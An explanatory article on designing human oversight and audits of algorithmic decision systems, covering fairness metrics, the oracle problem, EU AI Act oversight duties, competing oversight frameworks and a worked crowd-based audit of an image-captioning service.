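# Designing human oversight processes for auditing algorithmic systems

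## What it means for people to audit an algorithm

Auditing an algorithm means systematically examining how an algorithmic system behaves and comparing that behaviour with a stated standard, usually by giving the system inputs and studying its outputs. An algorithmic system is software that produces scores, decisions or content affecting people, together with the organisation that uses it. Examples include a bank and its credit model, or a social network and the program that orders its feed. The software does not have to use machine learning. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors EU institutions' use of personal data, covers systems that run on fixed rules as well as those that learn from data. One of its cases is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that from 2016 to 2019 compared tax records with the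 income that welfare recipients had declared, and often sent debt notices where the two disagreed.

Many of these systems are black boxes, meaning that people can see what goes in and what comes out, but not how the system produces its output. Sometimes this is because the owner keeps the code secret. Public code can also reveal little when the system's behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training. In that case, even the developers may be unable to say why an applicant got a particular score.

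Audits treat a system's behaviour as the evidence. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, reviewed 62 audits of public-facing systems. Most looked for distortion (29 audits), such as a search engine favouring certain news outlets, or discrimination (21). Bandy excluded studies of how people feel about a system because they examine human behaviour rather than the machine's. In that review, an audit is a search for harm. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, takes a broader definition from a recent book on the subject, in which an audit evaluates the claims, expectations or standards that apply to a system and can therefore find that the system meets them.

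Human oversight, which is broader than auditing, is the assigned work of monitoring a system and intervening to reduce the harm it may do. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, stress that it never arises by accident. Somebody must have the job, the training and enough control to act. An auditor may have no such control and may not work for the organisation.

### One case or many

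The most familiar kind of oversight is output review, in which a person checks individual outputs, often before they take effect. For example, a radiologist might correct an AI-generated report on one patient. The EDPS regards this real-time check as potentially the most consequential form of oversight because it can still prevent harm. However, output review has a limit that even a careful reviewer cannot overcome.

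A reviewer could read every application a lender refused without finding an indefensible decision, even if the lender treated one group worse than another. Suppose the lender approves 30% of applicants from one group and 20% from a second, equally qualified group. One refused applicant from the second group has a modest income and a short credit history, so refusal looks reasonable. The lender also refuses most of the first group, quite possibly including people with files just like this one. With 1,000 applicants in each group, it refuses 700 in the first and 800 in the second. At the first group's approval rate, 100 more people in the second would have received loans, but nothing in the 800 files shows which 100.

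Auditors can see the unequal treatment only by comparing the two groups, and they need a fairly large sample from each. Fifty applications from each group would give, on average, 15 approvals against 10, a gap of 10 percentage points. The standard error of that difference (the typical size of its random variation) is about 9 points, so chance could easily account for the gap. With 1,000 applications per group, the standard error falls to about 2 points, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

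Even conscientious reviewers may not soften the effect of a biased system if they don't see the totals. The EDPS describes an experiment in which researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, studied 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending, using one recommendation system designed to mitigate bias and one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

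Auditing across many cases has the opposite weakness, because it can miss an error in a single case. If the software misreads a borrower's income by a factor of ten, her refusal is one case in a rate computed over thousands, and the lender could make its two approval rates equal while repeating that mistake every day. She needs someone to look at her file soon, but monitoring for group fairness, as Gaube and colleagues describe it, uses data from days or weeks and protects later applicants. An organisation that wants to catch both kinds of failure has to audit individual cases as well as rates across many cases.

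### In, on and over the loop

Writers on oversight usually describe a person's position relative to a loop, the repeating cycle in which a system takes in data and acts on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the three standard positions. A person in the loop approves each decision. A person on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions. A person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. At the lender, these might be a loan officer who signs every decision, a supervisor who watches decisions and can stop them, and a risk committee that reads the quarterly figures. Output review belongs to the first two positions and auditing mostly to the third.

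"In the loop" and "on the loop" are loose spatial terms, so Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish them with a causal test based on whether the process would still produce decisions without the person. If it wouldn't, the person is in the loop and acts as a "gate". If it would, the person is on the loop and acts as a "switch", able to redirect the process but not needed to run it. A computer that acts only once a human approves therefore differs in kind from one that acts unless a human vetoes it in time, even if the two look similar on a screen. A person whose signature is required is a gate even if they no longer read what they sign. One reason Baum and Laux place oversight proper on the loop is that a gatekeeper belongs to the process and may need correcting like any other part of it.

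Documents differ in how they use the "loop" terms. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's data protection commission (PDPC) treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as the same thing, while the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* have "in command" as their third term. Baum and Laux extend "on the loop" to weekly log reviews and preset limits, much of which other writers would call "over the loop". Readers of a policy that uses these terms therefore have to find out what the person overseeing the system can actually do. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that the loop metaphor now serves mainly to make systems sound safe, much as greenwashing makes polluters look environmentally responsible.

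Each position has a weakness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates control in the loop as the strongest and slowest, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when volume rises. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite contrary evidence, makes this worse. Control on the loop depends on vigilance, which fades. Control over the loop works at any volume but detects harm to individuals late. Volume often determines which position is used. The ride-hailing company Grab, one of the PDPC's examples, makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute, so people can't approve each one, and the company reviews the model's performance instead.

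### Auditing from outside

An audit team inside the company can ask for logs, training data and the people who built the system, but it may not be independent. Diakopoulos suggests using "evaluation" or "assurance" instead of "audit" when a product team examines its own product. Outside auditors are more independent but have less access. The minimum is black-box access, which lets them enter inputs and observe outputs, and they have developed several ways to get it or work without it.

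Reading the code is the most direct of these methods, where the owner allows it or has published the code. Bandy found this method underexplored, although a growing number of influential algorithms are open source. A trained model's code may show only how the system learned, so an auditor would also want the model's parameters and data.

Querying the system is simpler. The auditor sends it a planned series of inputs, often through the same programming interface that business customers use, and records the outputs. For the lender, the inputs could be pairs of applications that are identical except for a detail that indicates the applicant's group. The auditor controls exactly what differs between the applications, but learns only how the system responds to the inputs they test.

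Some systems respond to a person's history, so a single query reveals little about them. To study these systems, auditors write programs called sock puppets that impersonate users, and let each one build up a record of searches or clicks. Bandy distinguishes these from "carrier puppets", whose activity affects the real system and may affect real people. For example, fake ride requests might raise the fare for passengers nearby. An auditor who uses carrier puppets has to consider whether the audit itself does harm.

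The last source is real users, whom researchers can pay to test a system and report what they see, or ask to donate the data their own accounts have accumulated. Diakopoulos considers donated data stronger evidence than data from simulated users because it records what happened to actual people and is harder for a company to dismiss. But researchers have less control, since real users differ from one another in many ways at once, and those who volunteer may not resemble those who don't.

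None of these methods lets an outsider order a change. Accountability is a relationship in which an organisation must explain its conduct to a person or body that can impose consequences. Diakopoulos says that an audit supplies information for accountability but does not guarantee it.

### When there is no answer key

All of these methods produce outputs, and somebody then has to judge whether the outputs are acceptable. Software engineers have for decades called this difficulty the oracle problem. A test oracle is a procedure that tells a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. The oracle for a program that squares numbers is trivial, since an input of 7 should return 49, but nobody has such a procedure for most interesting programs. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define "ground truth" as an imaginary oracle that always gives the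 right answer, and add that it is unknowable in all but the most trivial cases.

When engineers don't know what a program's output should be, they check the program against a written specification or an earlier version, or watch for crashes. A cleverer substitute is metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between two outputs when neither has a known right answer. For example, an auditor can expect a lender's decision to stay the same when only the applicant's sex is changed, even without knowing whether the application should be approved. This test is useful but partial, because software that relies on postcodes can pass it on every application and still approve 30% of one group and 20% of another if the groups live in different places.

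Barr and colleagues write that when no substitute is available, the standard must ultimately come from a person, who knows the norms and informal expectations that nobody wrote down. AI hasn't removed this dependence on people. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reviewed 83 studies in which language models supply the oracle, and people were still the most common source of ground truth for checking them (37 studies).

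Photo captions show how difficult an audit can be. In *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022) tried to measure five ways in which captions can cast a social group in a worse light. Some can be checked against the photo, such as whether a caption omits a person. Demeaning words can be found without the photo, though someone must first decide which words are demeaning. Stereotyping is harder to measure. For example, a captioning system might mention the football in a picture when a man stands beside it but not when a woman does. Every caption is true, so an auditor can find the fault only in the pattern across captions, and the pattern counts as a fault only because people hold certain views about what such patterns do. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) describes the same approach for image tags, where an auditor checks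 whether words for professions are applied more often to men and words for appearance more often to women.

Wang and colleagues compared the system's captions with captions that people had written. But they put "ground truth" in quotation marks, because the human captions might themselves be the source of a harm. Rankings raise a similar problem. Microsoft's *Fairlearn whitepaper* (2020) gives the example of an image search for "chief executive officer" that returns mostly men. The right proportion of women could be their share of today's executives or their share of the population, and auditors can't decide between the two by further testing.

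Human judgement therefore supplies the standard, and people's judgements differ. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) notes that even in ordinary software, one engineer's oracle may not match another's or a user's. When Bandy and a second coder sorted 12 of the audit studies by type of harm, they reached a kappa of 0.42, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect. After discussing their differences and revising the categories, they agreed completely on another 12. Discussion worked for two researchers with a shared purpose, but agreement is harder to reach among everyone a system affects. The computer scientist Iyad Rahwan's "society-in-the-loop" proposal aims for that wider agreement, and would monitor systems against terms that all those groups have agreed.

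### What fairness toolkits measure

Software can do some of the counting. *I think this is fair* (2025) lists the main open-source toolkits, including Microsoft's Fairlearn, IBM's AI Fairness 360, Google's What-If and Aequitas. They generally split a system's decisions by group and compute the differences. For the lender, one standard measure is the demographic parity difference, which is the gap between the two groups' approval rates (0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10). Another is equalized odds, which is met when the lender approves the same share of both groups among applicants who would repay, and also among those who wouldn't.

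These two measures can conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group that would repay, *t* the approval rate among those people and *f* the approval rate among the rest. The group's overall approval rate is then *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. Equalized odds requires *t* and *f* to be the same for both groups, so if the groups differ in *p*, their overall approval rates differ by the difference in *p* multiplied by (*t* − *f*). This gap is zero only when the lender approves people who would repay and people who wouldn't at the same rate. A lender that is more likely to approve people who would repay therefore can't satisfy both measures when the groups differ in *p*.

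A toolkit can compute different fairness measures, but people must choose between them. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) says that someone must decide which measure to use and which attribute defines the groups before calculating anything, and that data scientists usually make these decisions, not the people the system affects. Someone must also decide how large a gap is too large. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) calls fairness metrics "choices, not objective facts", and *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) treats choosing a metric as a form of the oracle problem, the difficulty of determining what a correct result is, with an answer that depends on the domain.

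Microsoft's whitepaper acknowledges that no software tool will "solve" fairness in all AI systems. Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions* adds that the library can't automatically choose a remedy for a gap it finds, and that the better place to intervene may be outside the model, in how an organisation gathers its data or monitors the system after release.

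## Why there is no shared framework, and what the proposals require

Where software can't supply the judgement, somebody has to decide which people will supply it, when they step in and what they may change. Lawyers, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have all proposed answers. But they use "human oversight" to describe jobs with little in common, and no proposal has become standard.

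### One phrase, several jobs

People who oversee an algorithmic system may be there for reasons other than catching its mistakes. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) cites a law article by Crootof and colleagues that separates several roles: correcting errors, supplying a justification for a decision, taking responsibility for it, slowing the process down, and helping the public deal with the system. Long review times are a good sign if an organisation wants reviewers to slow the process down, but if it wants them to correct errors, it needs to know how often they were right.

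Philosophers who write about "meaningful human control" ask for something different. Crick summarises Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, in which a system should respond to the relevant human reasons, and its behaviour should be traceable to people who understand their role and can bear responsibility. Neither condition requires anyone to watch the system while it runs.

European law alone contains two notions of human oversight. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, human involvement determines whether a restriction on automated decisions applies. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes the restricted practice as making a decision about a person by technical means without meaningful human involvement, and connects it with an €825 million fine on Uber. The EU's AI Act instead requires oversight for certain systems.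 A lender whose staff actually decide each application may fall outside Article 22 and still have to provide the oversight that the AI Act requires for its credit model.

California and Colorado treat human checks in nearly opposite ways. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post, describes a California law, effective 1 July 2027, that requires employers who rely primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone to have a person corroborate its output first. The post questions what that person adds if they check the output against the system's own numbers. Under a Colorado law on automated decisions, effective 1 January 2027, having a person look at the output can count against the employer. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) explains that once a recruiter has seen an applicant's score, the state presumes that the score influenced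 the decision. To rebut this, the employer needs evidence of what other information the recruiter had, how much time they had to decide, and whether they were free to overrule the score.

### Five foundations from five articles

A 2023 synthesis of research from several disciplines tried to gather the requirements into a single list. In October 2021, its two authors ran 15 Google Scholar searches covering the previous ten years and took the top 100 results from each. They kept 550 of those 1,500 records after reading titles, abstracts and keywords, then chose five articles and drew the requirements from them.

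The paper sorts its findings into five "foundations". Transparency means that people can access and understand a system's workings, and that somebody audits it. Explainability means that people can get understandable reasons for its outputs. Accountability covers who answers for which part of a decision, including decisions shared by several people and a machine. Trust depends on the public seeing real benefits and manageable risks. Law and ethics, which the five articles mention most, ranges from data protection and human rights to new regulators. On this view, an organisation can oversee a system properly only once all five are in place. The paper also concludes that solutions must fit their context, so a court's risk score and a hospital's diagnostic tool would need different arrangements.

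The authors aim to oversee black boxes, yet one requirement they collect is that the systems be well defined, comprehensible and predictable. Taken strictly, making transparency a precondition would exclude the systems that most need an audit. Auditors who send test inputs to a secret system do not need it to be transparent.

Five articles is also a small basis for a general list. They were chosen partly on a judgement of relevance, partly on citations, and with the aim of reflecting EU guidelines on human oversight, so any agreement between the five foundations and those guidelines is partly a result of the selection. The philosopher Luciano Floridi co-wrote three of the articles. None of the five is an experiment on human reviewers, so the list reflects what scholars think oversight needs and isn't evidence that reviewers who have these things catch more errors.

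The citation growth figures are overstated. The authors report "169% citation growth" for an article that went from 1,041 citations to 1,759, but 1,759 is 169% of 1,041, so the growth is 69%. The same error inflates the other four figures, including the largest, a reported 422% for an article that went from 9 citations to 38. Even correct figures would measure only attention. To their credit, the authors describe the synthesis as conceptual work and a first step.

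### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. To do that, they argue, a person needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, and oversight is effective only if the person has all four. The EDPS briefing on automated decisions builds on their work and describes real cases in which at least one of these was missing.

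Causal power means that the person overseeing a system can change what it does or what follows from it. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that it had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

Overseers need epistemic access to use their power well, which means knowing enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that reduces it. Judges in the Basque Country receive scores to help them decide cases from EPV-R, a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. According to the EDPS, judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret the scores, and some followed them uncritically.

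Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it through, which takes attention as well as freedom. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver could have intervened, but investigators found that she was watching a television show on her phone. They also faulted Uber for a design that did too little to keep her attentive. Sterz and colleagues would accept both findings, since they argue that oversight becomes ineffective when the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.

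A person with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due weight. The EDPS uses Robodebt, the Australian debt-notice scheme, to show what happens when overseers lack such intentions. Staff could in theory understand and override the automated notices, but management set targets that rewarded volume over accuracy, and many employees processed notices without proper review. The example is an awkward fit because staff may not have wished claimants any harm, and an employee who will miss a target by reading the files properly arguably lacks power too.

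Real failures often involve several conditions at once. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories to decide how much help they would get. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

Sterz and colleagues hold that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. They therefore sum up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. For example, a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the high rankings of applicants of colour is fully responsible but not effective. It also follows that an employer who doesn't give a reviewer the time or authority to intervene can't fairly hold them responsible for what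 they failed to stop.

To make the conditions usable, Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors in the system's design, the person and the workplace, and mark which conditions each one helps or harms. Training could help with all four conditions. Accountability can help or harm. People who must answer for their decisions may take more care, but someone who has to file a report after every override may let a bad output through to avoid the paperwork. Sterz and colleagues developed the list by reasoning, and they say parts of it still need considerable empirical research.

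The four conditions are more useful for explaining why oversight failed than for predicting whether it will work. If someone knows about a risk, can stop it, wants to and follows through, the risk falls almost by definition. It is harder to decide how much knowledge or power is enough, and words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" don't settle that. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness on the grounds that a factory robot may need a stop button while an admissions tool may need only a way to disregard its ranking. But they don't say how to decide what is enough in a given case.

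The conditions also describe the individual overseer, but some obstacles to oversight lie outside that person. However well a lender trains a loan officer, she lacks epistemic access to a gap in approval rates until someone gives her the totals.

The EDPS, a regulator, adopts the four conditions but replaces self-control with "agency", meaning that operators must be able to override the system when appropriate. Agency is close to causal power, and no condition on the EDPS's list obviously covers the distracted driver, although the EDPS discusses her crash in the same briefing. The EDPS also defines "effective" and "meaningful" oversight separately, while Sterz and colleagues treat them as the same thing.

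### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The AI Act requires oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in employment, education and access to essential services. Article 14 deals mainly with the company that develops the system (the provider), and Article 26 with the organisation that uses it (the deployer).

Under *Article 14* of the AI Act, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build these measures into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

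Article 14 then lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely.

Blue Note Logic's *Human oversight* reproduces a stricter rule for biometric identification, under which a deployer generally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

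The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Responsibility is therefore divided between the provider and the deployer, and oversight can fail even when the provider has built a stop button, because only the deployer can give an employee the authority and time to use it.

Sterz and colleagues, who analysed the near-final text, call the list in Article 14 a loose collection. It includes a concrete demand for a stop button, but also a demand for a proper understanding of the system's limitations, which could mean almost anything. Automation bias is the only psychological problem on the list, though exhaustion and other biases matter too. The list also omits the system's input, so a loan officer could interpret a score correctly without noticing that the software had misread the applicant's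 income. Little on the list directly requires overseers to have fitting intentions, because the law governs what people do and not why they do it.

European standards bodies are supposed to fill in the details. But an organisation that follows a technical standard is only presumed to comply, and Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will have to decide what "effective" means in individual cases.

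None of these duties applies yet. The requirements for stand-alone systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law firm Cooley, in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, dates its entry into force to 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. Another law firm, Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates:

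- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in regulated products.

FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also lists a deadline of 31 December 2030 for AI components of certain large EU computer systems. Until the duties apply, organisations can use Articles 14 and 26 to prepare, but there will be no record of enforcement to show whether the articles work.

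### What the UK committee wants

The UK has no equivalent law. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights calls the present legal landscape "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some of the harm that AI does, but no single body coordinates them, so people can be harmed and get no redress. The committee also objects that large technology companies can pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to prevent harm. It recommends an AI Bill, a new regulator with strong sanctions, and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

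Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, quotes the committee's view that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. A reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. This goes further than asking reviewers to remain aware of automation bias, since people can know about a bias and still have it. Crick adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act in the time available. He also points out that people affected by a decision can't challenge it without knowing that AI played a part in it.

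The committee can only make recommendations. The government had two months from 14 September 2026 to respond. The campaign group Privacy International reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the government had made no commitments by the deadline.

### Six versions of oversight compared

| Proposal or law | Who oversees | When | With what powers | Against which risk |
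|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 synthesis | Experts, the wider public and people affected | Throughout the system's life | Supervise, override and contest decisions | Unfair or socially harmful behaviour |
| Sterz and colleagues | At least one person who meets all four conditions | During operation, or afterwards by reversing decisions | Whatever is enough to reduce the risk in that setting | Mainly risks to safety and fundamental rights |
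| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Trained people whom the deployer assigns | While the system is in use | Disregard or override an output, or stop the system | Risks to health, safety or fundamental rights |
| EDPS | Trained operators, with outside auditors checking the oversight | Mainly before an output takes effect | Intervene and override without fear of consequences at work | Bias, wrong decisions and violations of rights |
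| Joint Committee on Human Rights | An informed, independent reviewer, with a new regulator for the whole field | When reviewing an automated outcome | Reach an independent view; the regulator could impose sanctions | Discrimination, loss of privacy and lack of redress |
| California's employment law | A person at the employer | Before discipline or dismissal | Corroborate the output | Discipline or dismissal by software alone |

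Most of these proposals require a person who understands the case and can act on that understanding. Only Sterz and colleagues and the EDPS make the person's intentions a condition. None of the proposals sets a minimum time per case or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

### Whether one framework would help

A common framework would let a regulator compare two employers and courts apply the same test to both. Sterz and colleagues argue that lower courts need a comprehensible definition of effective oversight to apply the AI Act uniformly. A structured set of conditions can also expose gaps, as theirs did with the missing input. The EDPS sees an urgent need for standardised frameworks and metrics, and fears that oversight will become a procedural formality without them.

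The same EDPS briefing also says that no one-size-fits-all model exists. The two positions are compatible if organisations use the same measurements but different procedures. However, even a shared measurement can mislead. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Suppose such a system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. Officers who override those 50 and officers who override 50 at random would both have a 95% follow rate, but the second group would catch only two or three of the errors.

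A framework general enough for every field may be too abstract to guide anyone. People designing a review process for a hospital would agree that it needs transparency and trust, but those principles don't tell them how many scans a radiologist can check in an hour. Sterz and colleagues concede that their own conditions are highly abstract, like the AI Act.

Making the framework more concrete brings the opposite danger, that organisations will treat it as a checklist. A lender could tick every box by having two trained reviewers, a working override button and a written policy giving them authority to use it. But if the two reviewers work seven hours each and have to check 800 refusals a day between them, they have about a minute for each file. In a review of research on algorithmic accountability, one of the five articles behind the 2023 synthesis, Wieringa warns against using a framework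 as a checklist and prefers a modular frame that helps people ask the questions that matter in their setting.

The stronger case is for asking every organisation the same questions and accepting that the answers will differ. Any organisation can ask whether its reviewers have the power, knowledge, attention and motive to intervene, but a hospital and a social network will need different amounts of each and different evidence that they have them. A regulator could still compare the answers if each organisation had to state its thresholds and show that it met them. This remains an argument from design, since none of the proposals includes a trial showing that organisations following it make fewer harmful decisions. The 2023 synthesis favours a similar compromise, a modular methodology in which the reviewers, tools and guidelines change with the domain.

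## A modular audit process in five phases

In *Modular oversight methodology*, Kyriakou and Otterbacher (2024) set out the adaptable process that their 2023 synthesis called for. A developer recruits a varied group of people online, shows them a system's output, and uses their judgements to decide whether the system's behaviour is acceptable. The process is an attempt to make society-in-the-loop practical.

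### Society in the loop

Rahwan (2017) begins *Society-in-the-Loop* with the ordinary human in the loop, who has two jobs. The first is to catch misbehaviour. If a clerk mistypes an applicant's age and a credit-scoring system rejects her as a minor, for example, someone who sees her photograph can spot the mistake. The second is to be accountable when the system does harm, because somebody has to bear the consequences and there is no known way to punish software.

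Both jobs are simplest when everyone wants the same thing from the system. Passengers and the airline both want the plane to land safely, so a pilot who watches the autopilot doesn't have to decide whose interests come first. But the designers of a program that controls millions of self-driving cars could protect passengers better by putting pedestrians at greater risk, and an expert who supervises the cars has no special right to make that choice. Rahwan sees this as the old political problem of balancing competing interests, including the interests of those who govern.

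Rahwan borrows his solution from political philosophy. Social contract theorists since Thomas Hobbes have argued that a government's power is legitimate because the governed consent to it. Rahwan proposes an algorithmic social contract for software with similarly wide effects, and sums up society-in-the-loop as human-in-the-loop plus a social contract. People still monitor and correct the system, but they hold it to terms the affected groups have agreed to.

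Those groups have to agree on how to trade off values, such as security against privacy or one definition of fairness against another, and on who gets which benefits and who bears which burdens. Settling one doesn't settle the other. For example, a town could agree that safety matters more than speed and still argue about whether passengers or pedestrians should get the extra safety.

Societies already make trade-offs of this kind. Rahwan points out that a speed limit of zero would end road accidents but also driving, so regulators look for a limit the public will accept and adjust it as they learn. A trade-off inside a car's software is harder to negotiate because it may result from many small design choices and can shift as the software learns from experience.

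Rahwan also sees a gap between professions. Lawyers and ethicists can't always state their expectations in terms that engineers can implement, and engineers can't always describe a system's behaviour so that ethicists can judge it. To find out what the public expects, Rahwan and colleagues built an online survey about dilemmas facing driverless cars, which had collected more than 30 million decisions by 2017. Rahwan suggests that professional algorithm auditors check whether systems comply, for example by sending sample job applications to a matching program to see whether it discriminates.

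The journalist Walter Lippmann argued in the 1920s that lay people can't know enough to decide policy questions. Rahwan accepts much of this but replies that experts can't dictate a society's values. An engineer can work out how a design shifts risk from passengers to pedestrians, but this doesn't make them an authority on how much risk pedestrians should bear.

### A managed crowd in place of a society

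Kyriakou and Otterbacher call society-in-the-loop a noble but impractical goal, because nobody can involve an entire society in an audit. They substitute a crowd from microtask platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, where people do short, simple jobs for pay.

The first people to sign up may be much alike, so the overseers (the developers and any other important stakeholders who run the process) manage the crowd's composition. Kyriakou and Otterbacher call this "diversity-in-the-loop". The overseers choose diversity factors, which are characteristics that might affect how a person judges the system, and monitor how many people with each characteristic have joined. Factors such as age and sex are easier to observe than factors such as values, socioeconomic background or having attended a bail hearing.

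The crowd then serves as the test oracle. Kyriakou and Otterbacher call it a "socio-oracle" and compare this approach to metamorphic testing, because people judge how outputs relate to inputs.

This arrangement leaves out an important part of Rahwan's proposal, because the crowd has no part in negotiating the algorithmic social contract it applies. The overseers write the contract before they recruit anyone, drawing on the relevant ethics and norms, the system's aims and the law. The crowd can help with the monitoring that Rahwan wanted, but the overseers make the two agreements. Affected groups have a say in them only if the overseers include their representatives, which the process allows but doesn't require.

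### The five phases at work

| Phase | Starting point | What the overseers do | Result | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | A system whose behaviour might harm people | Agree on the contract, crowd, diversity factors, metrics and task, then connect the system to the platform | A task that is ready to run | None |
| Recruitment | The task and the diversity factors | Open the task, pay workers and monitor who joins | A crowd with the intended mix | Change the diversity factors and recruit more people |
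| Inspection | The crowd and the system's outputs | Follow the judgements and metrics as they arrive | Judgements on the outputs | To recruitment, if the judgements are insufficient |
| Review | All the judgements | Analyse the numbers and comments | An assessment of the system's behaviour | To recruitment, if the judgements are insufficient or unrepresentative |
| Decision | The assessment | Decide what to do about the system | Reports, and possibly a fix or an overridden output | None |

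In Kyriakou and Otterbacher's example, a company is building a system for choosing among job candidates. It is considering a commercial service that writes short descriptions of photos of people, and it wants to know whether the service describes darker-skinned people in stereotyped ways. The service is a black box to the company. The details and numbers that follow are illustrative.

Kyriakou and Otterbacher consider preparation the most important phase. It starts with four sets of definitions, the first of which is the contract. The overseers here are two developers, a recruiter, an employment lawyer and a representative of job seekers. They agree that captions may mention clothing, setting and visible objects, but may not guess at a person's job or character. In this trade-off between values, recruiters give up some detail for the sake of equal treatment. The overseers also decide who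 bears the burden, agreeing that the company will accept a delay rather than expose candidates to biased captions. Finally, they agree that the share of captions that people object to may differ by at most 5 percentage points between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people.

The second set covers the platform, the size of the crowd and the budget. The overseers choose one platform and 60 workers. Each worker will judge 20 captions in about ten minutes for $3, which comes to $180 before the platform's fees. The third set covers diversity factors and metrics. The overseers decide that half the workers should have darker skin and that a caption counts as flagged when more than half of its judges object. The fourth set covers the task. The overseers write the instructions and collect 200 photos in similar clothes and settings, 100 of darker-skinned people and 100 of lighter-skinned people.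 The 60 workers will make 1,200 judgements, or six for each caption.

The developers then integrate the captioning service with the platform, so that each photo goes to the service and its caption goes to the workers. They also plan for the risks posed by any component that might behave unexpectedly.

When recruitment opens, 30 people join quickly, but only four of them have darker skin. The overseers reserve 26 of the remaining 30 places for darker-skinned workers, which restores the planned balance. If they had checked the balance only at the end, they would have had to throw away judgements or pay for more.

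During inspection, workers see each photo with its caption, and say whether they would object to the caption in a job application and why. The overseers notice that workers disagree about the caption "a security guard in a dark suit". Some consider it harmless, while others think a recruiter might take it as the candidate's actual job. Only two of the 60 workers have ever hired anyone, so the overseers add hiring experience as a diversity factor, return to recruitment and pay 20 people who have it. The new workers bring the total to 1,600 judgements, or eight per caption, and the total cost to $240.

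In the review phase, the overseers count the flagged captions. Workers flagged 24 of the 100 captions of darker-skinned people and 8 of the 100 captions of lighter-skinned people, a gap of 16 percentage points. The standard error is about 5 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Kyriakou and Otterbacher also call for a qualitative review, which here reveals a problem that the count missed. Of the flagged captions, 15 of the 24 and 3 of the 8 guess at a job. The service also calls several lighter-skinned men "businessman", which breaks the same term of the contract, but few workers objected to this flattering guess. Workers reported the captions that bothered them, and these did not always match what the contract prohibited.

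The overseers now have to decide whether to adopt, modify or reject the service. They can't adopt it unchanged, because the gap is more than three times the limit. A filter that deletes job titles might remove the 15 objections in one group and the 3 in the other, leaving 9 and 5. The resulting gap of 4 points would be within the limit, but the overseers designed the filter after reading these captions, and the standard error is still almost 4 points. They decide to modify the service by adding the filter, and to repeat the audit on 1,000 new photos from each group before launch. At eight judgements per caption, the repeat audit will require 800 workers and cost $2,400. If the gap is still above 5 points, the company will reject the service and look for another supplier.

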